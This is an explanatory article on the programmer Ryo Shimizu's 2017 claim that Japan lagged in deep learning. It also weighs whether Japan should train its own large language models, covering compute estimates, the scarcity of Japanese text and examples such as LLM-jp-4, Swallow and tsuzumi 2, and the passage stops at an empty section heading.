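# Ryo Shimizu on Japan's position in the AI race and domestic language models

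## Who Ryo Shimizu is, and what building a language model requires

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, born 1976) is a Japanese programmer, entrepreneur and writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who posts online as shi3z. In 2017 he argued that Japan had fallen behind in deep learning, the kind of machine learning that trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Deep learning has since led to the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the worry about Japan has become a more practical question of whether the country should build such models itself or adapt foreign ones. The answer depends partly on the chips, text and people needed to build one, and partly on what counts as building one, since people in Japan use "domestic model" to mean at least three different things.

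### Shimizu's career

As a student at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, Shimizu helped develop the operating system for a Microsoft game console. Shimizu joined Dwango, a Japanese internet and games company, in 1998 and later became vice president at Dwango North America. Shimizu left in 2003 to found the software company UEI and was still its president and chief executive in 2017. Shimizu's books include *Yoku wakaru jinkōchinō* (*Understanding AI*), a Japanese introduction to the subject.

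Shimizu described some of UEI's aims in an undated podcast interview, and the technology site TechWave published the interviewer's notes. The notes give the company's full name, Ubiquitous Entertainment, and the years at Dwango also match, so this is the same person. Mentions of Second Life and a note-taking app for the iPhone suggest that the interview took place in the late 2000s. Shimizu recalled being free to do nothing for the first six months at Dwango, and using the time to make more than 30 prototypes, including a web server and networked games. UEI was an attempt to keep working that way permanently. Shimizu wanted the company to act as a "translator" of university research, turning it into products that many people would use, and said that researchers' own attempts at business seldom went well, especially in Japan. According to the notes, the Information-technology Promotion Agency,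 a Japanese public body, had certified Shimizu as a "super creator", its title for exceptional programmers.

DeveloperZine's *教養とは、トークンを減らす技術である。清水亮氏が語るAI時代のエンジニアの資質*, an interview-based article from the second half of 2026, is the most recent record of Shimizu's career. It describes 清水亮 as the founder of GHELIA (ギリア) and as both an engineer and a manager. It is a fairly safe inference that this is the same Shimizu, because the name, the field and the combination of programmer and company head all match. But the name is not rare in Japan, and the article's introduction mentions GHELIA but not UEI. The interview concerns the working life of engineers now that AI writes much of the code. In its second part, *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」*, Shimizu says, roughly, that what remains for engineers is being human, which includes psychology, a broad education and ordinary kindness. In these remarks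 he takes no position on whether Japan should train its own models.

The source for Shimizu's view of Japan's place in AI is *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, which nippon.com published in Japanese on March 30, 2017 and in English on April 12. In June of that year, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Shimizu was therefore writing about deep learning before large language models existed in their present form. Shimizu may well have written about domestic language models since, but no such text has come to light, and it would be a mistake to infer a view on them from an article that could not have discussed them.

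### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of Japan is", a well-trained model assigns most of the probability to "Tokyo". To produce a whole answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. LLMs produce translations, summaries and computer code in the same way.

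The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A small model today has a few billion parameters, and they start out random. During training, software compares each prediction with the token that came next in the text and computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the right token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this process over the whole body of text. This long first phase is called pretraining. Developers then use shorter phases to teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

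A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build many applications. An LLM is one kind of foundation model, and a customer-service assistant and a legal search tool may both run on the same LLM. So a country without its own foundation models can still have plenty of AI products, but it will be building them on other countries' models.

### Compute, data and people

Compute means the amount of calculation that training or running a model needs, and by extension the chips that do it. For training there is a handy rule of thumb, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

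C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

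A recent Japanese model shows what the rule implies. In April 2026 a centre at Japan's National Institute of Informatics released LLM-jp-4 8B, which has about 8.6 billion parameters. According to JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, the centre used about 10.5 trillion tokens for pretraining and another 1.2 trillion for an intermediate phase. The total is 11.7 trillion, which often appears rounded up to 12. The sum is then:

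6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (11.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²³ operations

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for this work. The job would then take about 419,000 chip-hours, or about 17.5 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips.

One can check this estimate against models whose developers have disclosed the actual number of chip-hours. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on a little over 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and, at the same speed, 25 million chip-hours; *Shisa V2 405B* (Lin, 2025) puts the actual figure at more than 30 million. For Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B, the rule gives 500,000 hours, while Meta reported 1.3 million. The rule's estimates are therefore in the right range but tend to be low, because chips often run slower than assumed and training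 runs break down and restart. They also leave out every trial run before the final one. The actual total for LLM-jp-4 8B could easily have been double the estimated 419,000 hours.

Even so, this is a modest amount of compute by the field's standards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 60 times as many operations. The gap is this wide because model size and the amount of training text multiply, so a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text needs a hundred times the compute.

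There is a partial way around this. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the parameters take part in processing any one token, and N in the rule counts only those. The same centre released such a model alongside the 8B one, under the name LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B. It has about 32 billion parameters, of which, as the "A3B" indicates, about 3 billion are active at a time. On the same 11.7 trillion tokens the rule gives about 2.1 × 10²³ operations, so the model with nearly four times the parameters needs only about a third of the compute. (Its chips still have to hold all 32 billion parameters in memory.)

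Data is the second input, and the shortage of Japanese text is hard to fix with money. For LLM-jp-4, the centre assembled about 19.5 trillion tokens from the public internet and from government and parliamentary documents. JST reports that about 17.8 trillion of these were English and only about 700 billion, less than 4%, were Japanese. The centre ran experiments to decide how heavily to weight each part before settling on the 10.5 trillion tokens for pretraining. If it had used every Japanese token once, Japanese would have made up under 7% of that total. A larger share requires repeating the same Japanese text, and unless the centre repeated it many times, the model learned mostly from English. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some fifty times the centre's whole Japanese collection.

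Japanese law is not much of an obstacle because, as Lin notes, it permits developers to train on copyrighted works in almost all cases. However, it does not increase the amount of text available. Developers can also use existing LLMs to generate more training data, as the centre did for the intermediate phase, but that text reproduces patterns from the model that wrote it.

The third input is people who know how to do all this, and it is the hardest to quantify. Lin describes a research team at the Tokyo start-up Shisa.AI that was "basically just two people", who worked for almost five months. Much of what they knew came from failures. Most of the new techniques they tried from research papers did not work, but patiently improving the training examples did. One stage of training crashed every time they ran it on 30 machines and succeeded only on 32. The university project behind the Swallow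 models is larger. Institute of Science Tokyo's *Swallow LLM* lists 24 current members, who divide up the work of collecting text, training, later tuning and evaluation. Seventeen are students, six of them undergraduates.

Those teams are surprisingly small, but both start from a foreign model. Their sizes are weak evidence of how many people it takes to train a large model from scratch, and even weaker evidence of how many it takes to compete with the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

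### Three things called a "domestic model"

When a developer announces that a domestic model has caught up with a well-known American one, a Japanese team may have trained a strong model from scratch, or it may have improved one of Meta's. To tell which, you need to know where the model's parameters came from.

In the strictest sense, a domestic model is one that a team in Japan trains from scratch, starting from random parameters. LLM-jp-4 8B meets this definition even though it uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, as does the larger LLM-jp-4 model, which uses that of Alibaba's Qwen3. The centre did all of the training itself, so the models contain no inherited parameters that would be subject to a foreign company's licence. 日本時事新聞's *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応* (2026) reports that the centre released three LLM-jp-4.1 models on September 28, 2026, under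 a licence that allows commercial use.

A second kind starts from a foreign open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run). A Japanese team then continues the pretraining on new text, much of it Japanese, still training the model to predict the next token. For example, researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology built Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B, from March 2025, on Meta's Llama 3.3. Anyone who uses Swallow must comply with Meta's licence.

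Continued pretraining is attractive because it takes less computation than training from scratch. LLM-jp's *Overview of Japanese LLMs*, a list maintained by volunteers, separates these models from those built from scratch and gives token counts for some of them. Japanese Stable LM Beta 70B, an older model built on Llama 2, received 100 billion additional tokens. By the rule above, that took about 4.2 × 10²² operations, or 29,000 chip-hours. This is a fourteenth of the estimate for LLM-jp-4 8B, a model one-eighth the size. Some models on the list were built on models that were themselves adapted from others. The Japanese company KARAKURI, for example, trained one of its models on top of a Swallow model, which the Swallow team had built on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

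The loosest sense covers a foreign model that a Japanese team has only fine-tuned. Fine-tuning skips the further pretraining and adjusts the model's behaviour with a much smaller set of examples. Shisa.AI made Shisa V2 405B, released in June 2025, from the version of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The team trained it first on sample requests with good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. On Shisa.AI's own tests, the average score in Japanese rose from 72.39 to 80.49, while the English score barely changed.

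The company called the result a 国産モデル, a domestically produced model, in its Japanese press release, and Lin calls it the "highest performing LLM ever trained in Japan". Lin openly credits Meta, whose licence requires the model's official name to begin with "Llama". The fine-tuning took about 69,000 chip-hours, on chips that another company, Ubitus, provided for free. Meta had already used more than 30 million chip-hours on the original model, so it did well over 99% of the total computation.

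## Why Shimizu said Japan had fallen behind

Shimizu's case in *Deep Learning’s Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup* is brief, and he does not lay it out in steps. Reconstructed, it goes roughly like this:

1. Japan organised its AI research late.
2. Deep learning experts are scarce everywhere, because few people worked on machine learning in the 1990s, and they are scarcer still in Japan.
3. The senior professors who steer Japanese research programmes built their careers on older methods and know little about deep learning.
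4. Japanese universities tend to look down on deep learning.
5. As a result, Japanese researchers have stalled while their counterparts in China, Europe and the United States produce a stream of breakthroughs.

Of the reasons Shimizu gives, the late start matters least, because the rest of his argument stands without it. He does not list a shortage of chips as a reason. He mentions weak computers only as a past obstacle that held up machine learning everywhere until more powerful machines arrived in the early 2000s, so the article is not an early warning about Japan's supply of AI chips.

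### Three generations of AI

Shimizu divides AI research into three "generations", a scheme of his own. The first covers the British mathematician Alan Turing's broad ideas about machine intelligence, including neural networks. The second is signal and information processing, whose researchers try to work out the logical structure of intelligence and rebuild it in software. Shimizu says more than 90% of AI researchers, in Japan and elsewhere, belong to this second generation, and he credits them with the World Wide Web and Google's search engine. The third is deep learning.

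The more common history of AI has three booms. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, lists them in undated university slides: search and reasoning from 1956 through the 1960s, expert knowledge in the 1980s, and machine learning from about 2013. Shimizu's generations are ways of doing AI rather than periods, so neural networks can appear in the first and return in the third. Matsuo also treats the web as a source of data for the latest boom, not as a product of AI, and few computer scientists would disagree.

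Shimizu calls deep learning the third generation and everything most researchers do the second, which suggests that most researchers are out of date. Events have largely confirmed this, but the classification itself is not evidence for it.

### Did Japan start late?

The strongest version of this claim appears in an unsigned summary above the article, probably written by nippon.com's editors rather than Shimizu. According to the summary, Japanese researchers first thought about intelligent machines in the mid-1980s, three decades after the Americans. That is wrong. *AI R&D in Japan* (2024), a history from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), dates Japanese work on language, speech and images to around 1960 and full-scale research on processing Japanese to the 1970s. In 1982 the trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project, a national programme to build machines that could reason.

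*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 essay on nippon.com by a University of Tokyo academic (apparently Matsuo), puts that project's funding at ¥57 billion and says it alarmed the United States and Europe. The essay also credits Japanese researchers with some of the ideas behind deep learning. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of the broadcaster NHK, announced a pattern-recognition system called the neocognitron. It was good at reading handwritten characters, but computers were then too weak to show what else it could do. Shun'ichi Amari did early theoretical work on neural networks.

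Shimizu's own text contains only two facts about Japan falling behind. No Japanese researcher attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) formed in 1986. The 30-year gap is misleading because it compares a workshop with a learned society. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence formed in 1979, so Japan was seven years behind in forming a society.

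*从“先驱”到“跟不上步伐”，日本反思AI落后* (Liu, Pan and Yan, 2025), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, argues that Japan did not start late, but that its research stagnated for a long time after the Fifth Generation project ended unsuccessfully in 1992. Masashi Sugiyama, who heads the AI centre at the research institute RIKEN, told an interviewer in spring 2024 that the technology had advanced quickly from the 2000s, mainly in North America, and that Japan had been slow to respond but was catching up. Both accounts fit the rest of Shimizu's argument better than the 1986 date does. He complains about older professors, and a country that had worked on AI since 1960 and then missed deep learning would have more of them than one that began in 1986.

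### How scarce were the experts?

Shimizu wrote that hardly a university or research organisation in Japan had a dedicated deep learning researcher, but he gave no count. The nearest count is a 2018 tally of AI experts by country, cited in *The advent of medical artificial intelligence* (Ishii, Ebner and colleagues, 2020). The last column below shows the tally's figures divided by each country's approximate population that year.

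| Country | AI experts, 2018 | Share of world total | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,295 | 46% | 31 |
| China | 2,525 | 11% | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 1,475 | 7% | 22 |
| Japan | 805 | 3.6% | 6.4 |

So Japan did have few experts. The United Kingdom had nearly twice as many with about half the population. Ishii and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by the newspaper group Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier, in which the University of Tokyo was the only Japanese institution among the 100 organisations with the most-cited AI papers. The government set up a council on AI strategy in 2016 partly because of the shortage.

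But Japan had more than three times as many experts per head as China, which Shimizu placed among the leaders. China had more experts in total, and its companies could probably spend more. Shimizu named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and China's Baidu as the firms bidding for the few people available, so a Japanese university could have trained excellent people and still lost them to these firms. According to the 2015 essay, Google hired the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in 2013 and the next year paid about ¥40 billion for DeepMind, then a small British start-up. That is about 70% of the budget of the whole Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation.

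The tally also covers AI in general, so it cannot confirm that Japan had almost no deep learning researchers. Taken literally, that claim looks exaggerated. The Tokyo start-up Preferred Networks released Chainer, a software toolkit for building neural networks, in June 2015, and MEXT reports that it won wide support among researchers in the early days of deep learning. RIKEN opened its AI centre in April 2016 with plans to study the principles of deep learning. Chainer's later history gives Shimizu some support, since Preferred Networks began working with Meta on PyTorch, a rival toolkit, in December 2019. Toyota had also placed its new AI research company in Silicon Valley in January 2016, as one would expect if the experts were there.

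More recent figures tend to measure a wider shortage. Tanabe (2024), in *不足するAI人材の育成は間に合うのか*, cites a 2019 forecast from the economy ministry that Japan would be short of up to 124,000 AI workers by 2030. That figure includes people who plan products and services using AI, which helps explain why it is about 150 times the 2018 count of experts. 荒川 and 河野 (2025), in *AI時代のデジタル人材育成*, report that 85.1% of Japanese companies lack staff to carry out digital transformation, a far higher share than in the United States or Germany. Most of those companies need people who can reorganise a business around software, which is a different job from designing neural networks. The figures suggest that Japan's shortage of technical staff has persisted, but they don't show whether the particular shortage Shimizu described has eased.

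### Senior professors and a remark about a session title

Shimizu said many of the top professors directing the new deep learning programmes were little better than novices. He also said that specialists in machine learning and in deep learning often disagreed, which made it hard for institutes to decide what to fund.

The 2015 essay starts from much the same fact but reaches the opposite conclusion, counting Japan's "ample" supply of AI people as a strength. Students from the Fifth Generation years had become professors and were teaching their successors, and JSAI had 3,000 members, against 5,000 to 6,000 in the American-based association. The professors' knowledge probably carried over to deep learning less than the essay suggests, because the Fifth Generation project was about logical reasoning, while a deep learning system learns its own representations from data. Their general training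 in mathematics and programming would still have been useful.

Matsuo later came closer to Shimizu's view. In *IT・AIの進化と地方再生* (松尾, 2022), slides for a talk that Japan's Cabinet Office published, he said Japan should avoid leaving teaching only to older staff, because they then teach whatever they happen to know. He wanted young people to teach other young people. This supports Shimizu's view, but neither of them compares Japan with other countries. Neural networks were unfashionable almost everywhere before 2012, and American departments also had plenty of professors trained in something else. Older professors may well have had more control over hiring and budgets in Japan than elsewhere, but Shimizu does not show this, and without it his argument does not explain why Japan in particular fell behind.

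Shimizu supports his charge that universities looked down on deep learning with an anecdote. The economy ministry asked him to help plan two sessions on deep learning for JSAI's annual meeting in June 2016. While the planners discussed titles, one academic joked that nobody would consider going to a session with "deep learning" in its name. The remark astonished Shimizu, who took it as a sign that many Japanese researchers thought little of the subject.

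The joke is weak evidence, because it was one speaker's guess about other people's tastes. Shimizu does not report how many people came to the sessions, which would have tested that guess directly. The story also contains evidence of interest in deep learning, since a ministry wanted two sessions on it at the country's main AI meeting. Shimizu adds that deep learning made up only a small fraction of the topics there, which is better evidence than the joke, but he gives no number and no foreign conference for comparison. He is cautious about the cause, saying only that his dealings with academics had left him "wondering" whether rigid thinking was to blame.

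Comments by Daisuke Okanohara, who runs Preferred Networks, make this suspicion more plausible. He told MEXT that people blame AI researchers when projects fail, and may criticise them for returning to ideas that did not work before. Neural networks had already disappointed researchers, so an academic culture like that would have been hard on anyone who returned to them early.

### Translation and go

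Shimizu's best evidence that Japan had fallen behind concerns its research methods. In November 2016 Google introduced a neural machine translation system, and Google Translate improved sharply. According to Shimizu, this astonished Japanese researchers. He wrote that most Japanese research money went to natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) and machine translation, and that much of that work rested on the belief that analysing language would reveal how the mind works.

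The sentence 東京に住んでいます, "I live in Tokyo", shows why this was a threat. Word for word it is roughly "Tokyo-in living-am", with no subject and no spaces. A translation system built on linguistic analysis would split it into words, identify each word's grammatical role, work out that the missing subject is the speaker, move the verb forward and produce the English. Researchers could spend a career on any one of those steps. Errors also accumulate. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 77% of the time.

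An end-to-end system has none of these hand-designed steps. Developers give one neural network a huge number of sentences paired with their translations. The network estimates the probability of a translation one word (or piece of a word) at a time, where *s* is the original sentence and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the words of the translation:

*p*(translation | *s*) = *p*(*w*₁ | *s*) × *p*(*w*₂ | *s*, *w*₁) × *p*(*w*₃ | *s*, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

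Training lowers the same −ln *p* penalty that developers use for large language models. It adjusts every parameter to improve the final translation, so no linguist has to tell the network what a verb is, though the network may learn something like grammar along the way. A better method of finding a sentence's missing subject might once have earned a researcher several publications, but it has no obvious place in this system.

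Shimizu wrote that Japanese researchers had to accept that Google might have found the way forward or risk continuing down a dead end. He soon turned out to be right. The transformer came less than three months after the Japanese version of his article, and Vaswani and colleagues tested it first on translation. Linguistic analysis is still useful, for instance for finding out what a model gets wrong, but no one builds a leading translation system with it anymore.

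The episode's relevance to Japan is less clear, since the same change overtook linguists in every country. Japan suffered more only if it had put a larger share of its effort into the old approach than other countries had. Shimizu says it had but gives no figures, though the ministry's decades of work on processing Japanese make his claim believable.

Shimizu's other example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, which beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind had trained one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and the program used both to search ahead. The training data for the second network came from games between versions of the first. Shimizu describes this slightly inaccurately when he says the two networks played each other.

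Japan had more to lose in computer go than Shimizu mentioned. In a July presentation at the Foreign Press Center Japan (2016), Matsuo recalled that Japan had led computer go research in 2015. Programs still played at amateur level, and people in the field thought it would take another ten years to beat professionals. DeepMind overtook everyone within about a year. This example shows Japan falling behind more clearly than the translation system does, because Japan had actually held the lead in go. After AlphaGo's victory, the University of Electro-Communications, where Shimizu had studied, ended its computer go tournament.

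### Matsuo's more hopeful view

Matsuo drew a different conclusion from that year's events. In August 2016, he told The Japan Times, "In deep learning, Japan still has a great chance to compete." He accepted that Japan lagged behind Silicon Valley in conventional internet services, but thought it could become a world leader in deep learning.

The 2015 essay gives three reasons for this kind of optimism: an ageing country needs robots, Japanese manufacturers already make good hardware and sensors, and careful engineers should be good at tuning a network's settings. It still placed Japan in a "second pack" far behind the leaders. The essay was largely about selling machines with AI inside them, whereas Shimizu was counting research breakthroughs. He also welcomed investment in AI by Toyota and the robot maker FANUC.

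One of the reasons Shimizu gave in the essay is wrong for large language models, given the shortage of Japanese text. He argued that language had been a barrier on the internet but would not be one in AI, because algorithms were what counted. That was reasonable for image recognition in 2015.

By April 2022 Matsuo sounded less confident. In its slides, the Matsuo Lab warns against plans that rely on AI alone and have no prospect of winning, and recommends combining AI with fields where Japan is already strong. It also explains the lag differently, saying that Japan failed to invest in information technology over the long term or to see how much it mattered. If that is right, the attitudes Shimizu met in universities were one symptom of wider neglect, and replacing the professors would not have been enough.

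Others have stressed resources. In a 2019 article for Japio, a Japanese patent-information organisation, staff of Japan's national AI research centre wrote that a few American companies had gathered the data, computing power and people, and that public researchers in Europe and the United States shared their alarm. Shiono and colleagues (2025), in *生成AIの開発競争をめぐる地経学*, likewise treat national strength in AI as a combination of money, talent, compute and institutions. Shimizu's article discusses talent and, in its complaints about universities, institutions, but it hardly mentions money or compute.

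Shimizu's conclusion that Japan had fallen behind has held up better than his explanation for it. The preface to *AI白書2019*, a white paper from the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), put Japan far behind the United States and China, though it focused mainly on the use of AI in industry. 大和総研 (2025), a Japanese research institute, says that model development is led mainly by those two countries and that Japan and others have to depend on foreign technology. Shimizu had also listed Europe among the leaders, which no longer looks right.

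Opinions about Japan's future in AI still vary widely. In *Has Japan already capitulated in the great global AI race?*, Sugita (2025) sees the country heading for its worst defeat since the Second World War, while the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2025) thinks it has everything it needs to become a leader.

### What Shimizu has said since

Shimizu's later remarks only touch on these questions. *あらゆる産業がAI化する時代を、僕らが作る*, an interview from late 2020 or later published by the investment firm Globis Capital Partners, describes him as chief executive of GHELIA and former president of UEI, which confirms that he is the GHELIA founder in the 2026 interviews. He says he chose to work with Sony partly because it was one of the few Japanese companies able to compete globally. He had visited foreign companies after Japanese firms bought them and seen key people leave because they didn't want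 to work for an owner they had never heard of. At a San Francisco company that Sony had bought, staff were proud of the new owner and stayed.

This remark about talent differs from Shimizu's complaint in 2017. The difficulty he describes now is retaining skilled people abroad, because they do not know or respect most Japanese companies. In the same interview, the investor Ryohei Minami complained more directly that too few people can put AI to practical use.

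The 2026 interviews are about how the job has changed. DeveloperZine introduces the first part by noting that AI can now write a clone of a spreadsheet program in 30 minutes. Neither this nor Shimizu's emphasis on human qualities shows that Japan's shortage of technical people matters less than it did, because the people he found missing in 2017 were deep learning researchers, and a tool that writes spreadsheet programs does not replace them. No later statement by Shimizu on how far Japan trails the United States and China has been found, so it is not known whether he has changed his mind.

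## Whether Japan should build its own foundation models

The only material found from Shimizu on domestic LLMs is a set of test scores. *shisa 7b v1*, written by the developers of a small Japanese-English model, compares it with others on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test in which a strong LLM marks other models' answers out of 10. The paper credits eight of the scores to "shi3z". Of these, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got 8.41. The best Japanese entry, which the Tokyo company ELYZA had adapted from Meta's Llama 2, got 4.86. An early LLM-jp model with 13 billion parameters came last with 1.31.

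These models were from 2023, and the gap could be a reason to give up or to spend more. In the texts found so far, Shimizu does not interpret the scores, so it is unclear which conclusion he drew, if either. Nor does he discuss Japan's supply of AI chips or a government programme for LLMs. He mentioned Preferred Networks hopefully in 2017, years before it built an LLM.

### The case in four premises

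Other people have made the case for building, usually a piece at a time. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Depending on foreign AI suppliers is risky and expensive.
2. Foreign models serve Japanese language and culture less well.
3. Building models trains people whom Japan lacks.
4. Japan can afford to build models that are good enough to use.
5. Therefore Japan should build its own.

The conclusion is vaguer than it looks, because "build" can mean training a model from scratch or adapting a foreign open-weight model, which costs far less. Training from scratch has to be justified by a benefit to Japan that adaptation would not provide, and much of the case is weak on this point.

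Shimizu does not address the premises about dependence and cost. His 2017 article contains some evidence against the premise about language, since its main example was Google's improved translation. He comes closest to accepting the premise about people, because he complained about the shortage of researchers, but he did not propose a national model as the remedy.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

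Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, declared in June 2023 that Japan must be able to develop cutting-edge AI on its own. The Daiwa Institute of Research (大和総研), which reports this, is also concerned that payments for foreign AI services leave the country. In the lecture slides *LLM-jp* (黒橋, 2024), Sadao Kurohashi (黒橋禎夫), who heads the National Institute of Informatics, cites economic security as a reason to build domestic models.

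In slides from November 2025, Yuta Akimoto, an official in the economy ministry's AI strategy office, attributed Japan's slow growth mainly to weak investment at home. Japan's capital stock grew by 0.66% a year from 1995 to 2022, against 1.92% in the United States, while its productivity growth was comparable to other countries'. He then turned to the ministry's AI subsidies and domestic computing capacity. His argument supports investing more in Japan, but not specifically in language models.

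If Japan depends on foreign models, a foreign company could cut off access or raise its prices, and confidential data could end up abroad. Downloading an open-weight model avoids most of these risks. A hospital that runs Llama on its own machines sends Meta no data, and Meta cannot delete the hospital's copy. But Meta can decline to release the next version. Japan would then be stuck with ageing models, and if its developers had only ever adapted other people's work, they would have to learn pretraining from the beginning. Maintaining that skill is a good reason to train some models from scratch, although not every ministry and bank would need to use them.

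A foreign model might also behave badly in ways its buyers do not notice. In *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない 「中国製LLMは危険な指示を実行」発言で話題の専門家に補足してもらった* (October 2026), 村田 interviewed an expert whose remark about Chinese LLMs carrying out dangerous instructions had attracted attention. The expert's considered view was that a model's country of origin is not the essential issue. This seems right, at least in that a careful buyer has to test a Japanese model too.

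NTT's tsuzumi 2 is a good test of what customers want from a domestic model. Its developers report in *tsuzumi* that they trained the 28.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on more than 10 trillion tokens. According to クラウド Watch's *エフサステクノロジーズとNTT西日本、純国産LLMによるオンプレミスAI基盤を提供* (2026), Fsas Technologies and NTT West finished testing it in August 2026 on the kind of servers that customers keep on their own premises. The two companies are targeting government offices, research institutes, financial firms and manufacturers that handle sensitive information.

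In October NTT West and the city of Ibaraki, near Osaka, announced a trial of tsuzumi 2 in some of the city's schools. Staff will use the model to search, summarise and draft documents, and the partners will check whether it saves work and is safe and easy to use (梅林, 2026, *小中学校の校務に“自前運用”の国産LLM NTT西と茨木市が全国初の実証*). In both cases, the main attraction is that the customer keeps control of its documents. An open-weight foreign model on the same servers would offer the same control.

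In 2024 Nvidia announced that SoftBank and other Japanese cloud companies were building on its hardware, and that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions was using it to develop Japanese LLMs. The public research supercomputer ABCI 3.0 also runs on Nvidia chips. *日本の1350億ドルAI革命*, published by Introl, which sells data-centre services, puts SoftBank's target at more than 10,000 chips and that of the cloud company Sakura Internet at 10,800. Japan's chip supply is growing, but a Japanese model that replaces an American one would still depend on Nvidia, an American supplier, if it runs on these machines. Chips already in Japan would, like downloaded models, keep working if new deliveries stopped.

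### Japanese language and culture

Kurohashi told a panel of language researchers in March 2023 that ChatGPT had learned from very little Japanese text, and that Japan therefore needed an open model trained on enough good Japanese as well as English. The Daiwa Institute of Research (大和総研) similarly says that foreign models can work in Japanese, but that their developers have not tuned them to the language and its cultural background.

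In *Two problems with Japanese LLMs*, nishio complains that people conflate two separate issues and dismiss Japanese LLMs while thinking about only one of them. nishio compares AI that works across languages to a newly discovered oil field, with each language as a pipe. Speakers whose language has a narrow pipe get less of the oil. On this view, Japanese speakers can have a good reason to care how well AI handles Japanese even if a Japanese model loses to a larger American one. But improving how well AI handles Japanese does not require Japan to build its own foundation model.

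The institute's own models also show how hard Kurohashi's demand is to meet, because so little of the text the centre collected for LLM-jp-4 was Japanese. Developers who train from scratch control the mix of training text, but they are still limited by how much Japanese text exists.

Building a model from scratch has the advantage of giving developers control over the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. NTT's developers fitted theirs to Japanese grammar and vocabulary, and report that it represents Japanese text much more compactly. If an ordinary tokenizer cuts a document into 1,000 tokens and a better one cuts it into 600, a model of a given size needs about 40% less computation to read the document with the better one, and more text fits within the model's limit. Replacing the tokenizer of a finished foreign model is possible but awkward, because the model has already learned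 what the old tokens mean. A better tokenizer reduces computation more than it improves the model's understanding of Japanese.

The test results are encouraging but hard to interpret. In slides that MEXT (2026) published in April, the LLM-jp-4 models score 7.54 to 7.82 on MT-Bench, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is far above the 1.31 in the 2023 scores credited to shi3z, but the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, got 8.41 in 2023, so the later marking must have been stricter, perhaps because a different LLM did it. If so, the raw scores understate how far LLM-jp has come. But GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and was nearly two years old when the LLM-jp-4 models came out, so beating it does not show that they handle Japanese better than today's foreign models do.

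An older case suggests that a Japanese model can have a clear edge in knowledge of Japanese business. In May 2024 the Tokyo company Stockmark (2024) reported on a 100-billion-parameter model it had trained with government support. On Stockmark's own set of 50 business questions, the model scored 0.90 and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo scored 0.64. Stockmark's much smaller 13-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4-turbo, with 0.80. The small model was very unlikely to be more capable overall, so the questions probably tested local knowledge that GPT-4-turbo lacked. That knowledge matters to Stockmark's customers, but a company can also supply it by training an existing model further or letting the model search a database.

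The Swallow team adapts existing models, and Google DeepMind's *Institute of Science Tokyo creates powerful Japanese-focused LLM with Gemma 2* describes a version built on Google's open-weight Gemma 2. Foreign companies have also begun adapting models to Japanese. In February 2026 Nvidia released a Japanese version of its own open model with 9 billion parameters, using artificial training text that it generated from profiles of imaginary Japanese people. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-Japanese の推論チュートリアル* presents this line of models as support for "sovereign AI", which usually means a country's ability to develop and run AI with little dependence on foreign suppliers. As a foreign supplier itself, Nvidia has an obvious interest in a definition that leaves room for such companies. Still, its decision to adapt models to Japanese weakens the argument that Japan should build models from scratch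 because foreign developers neglect the language.

### Training people

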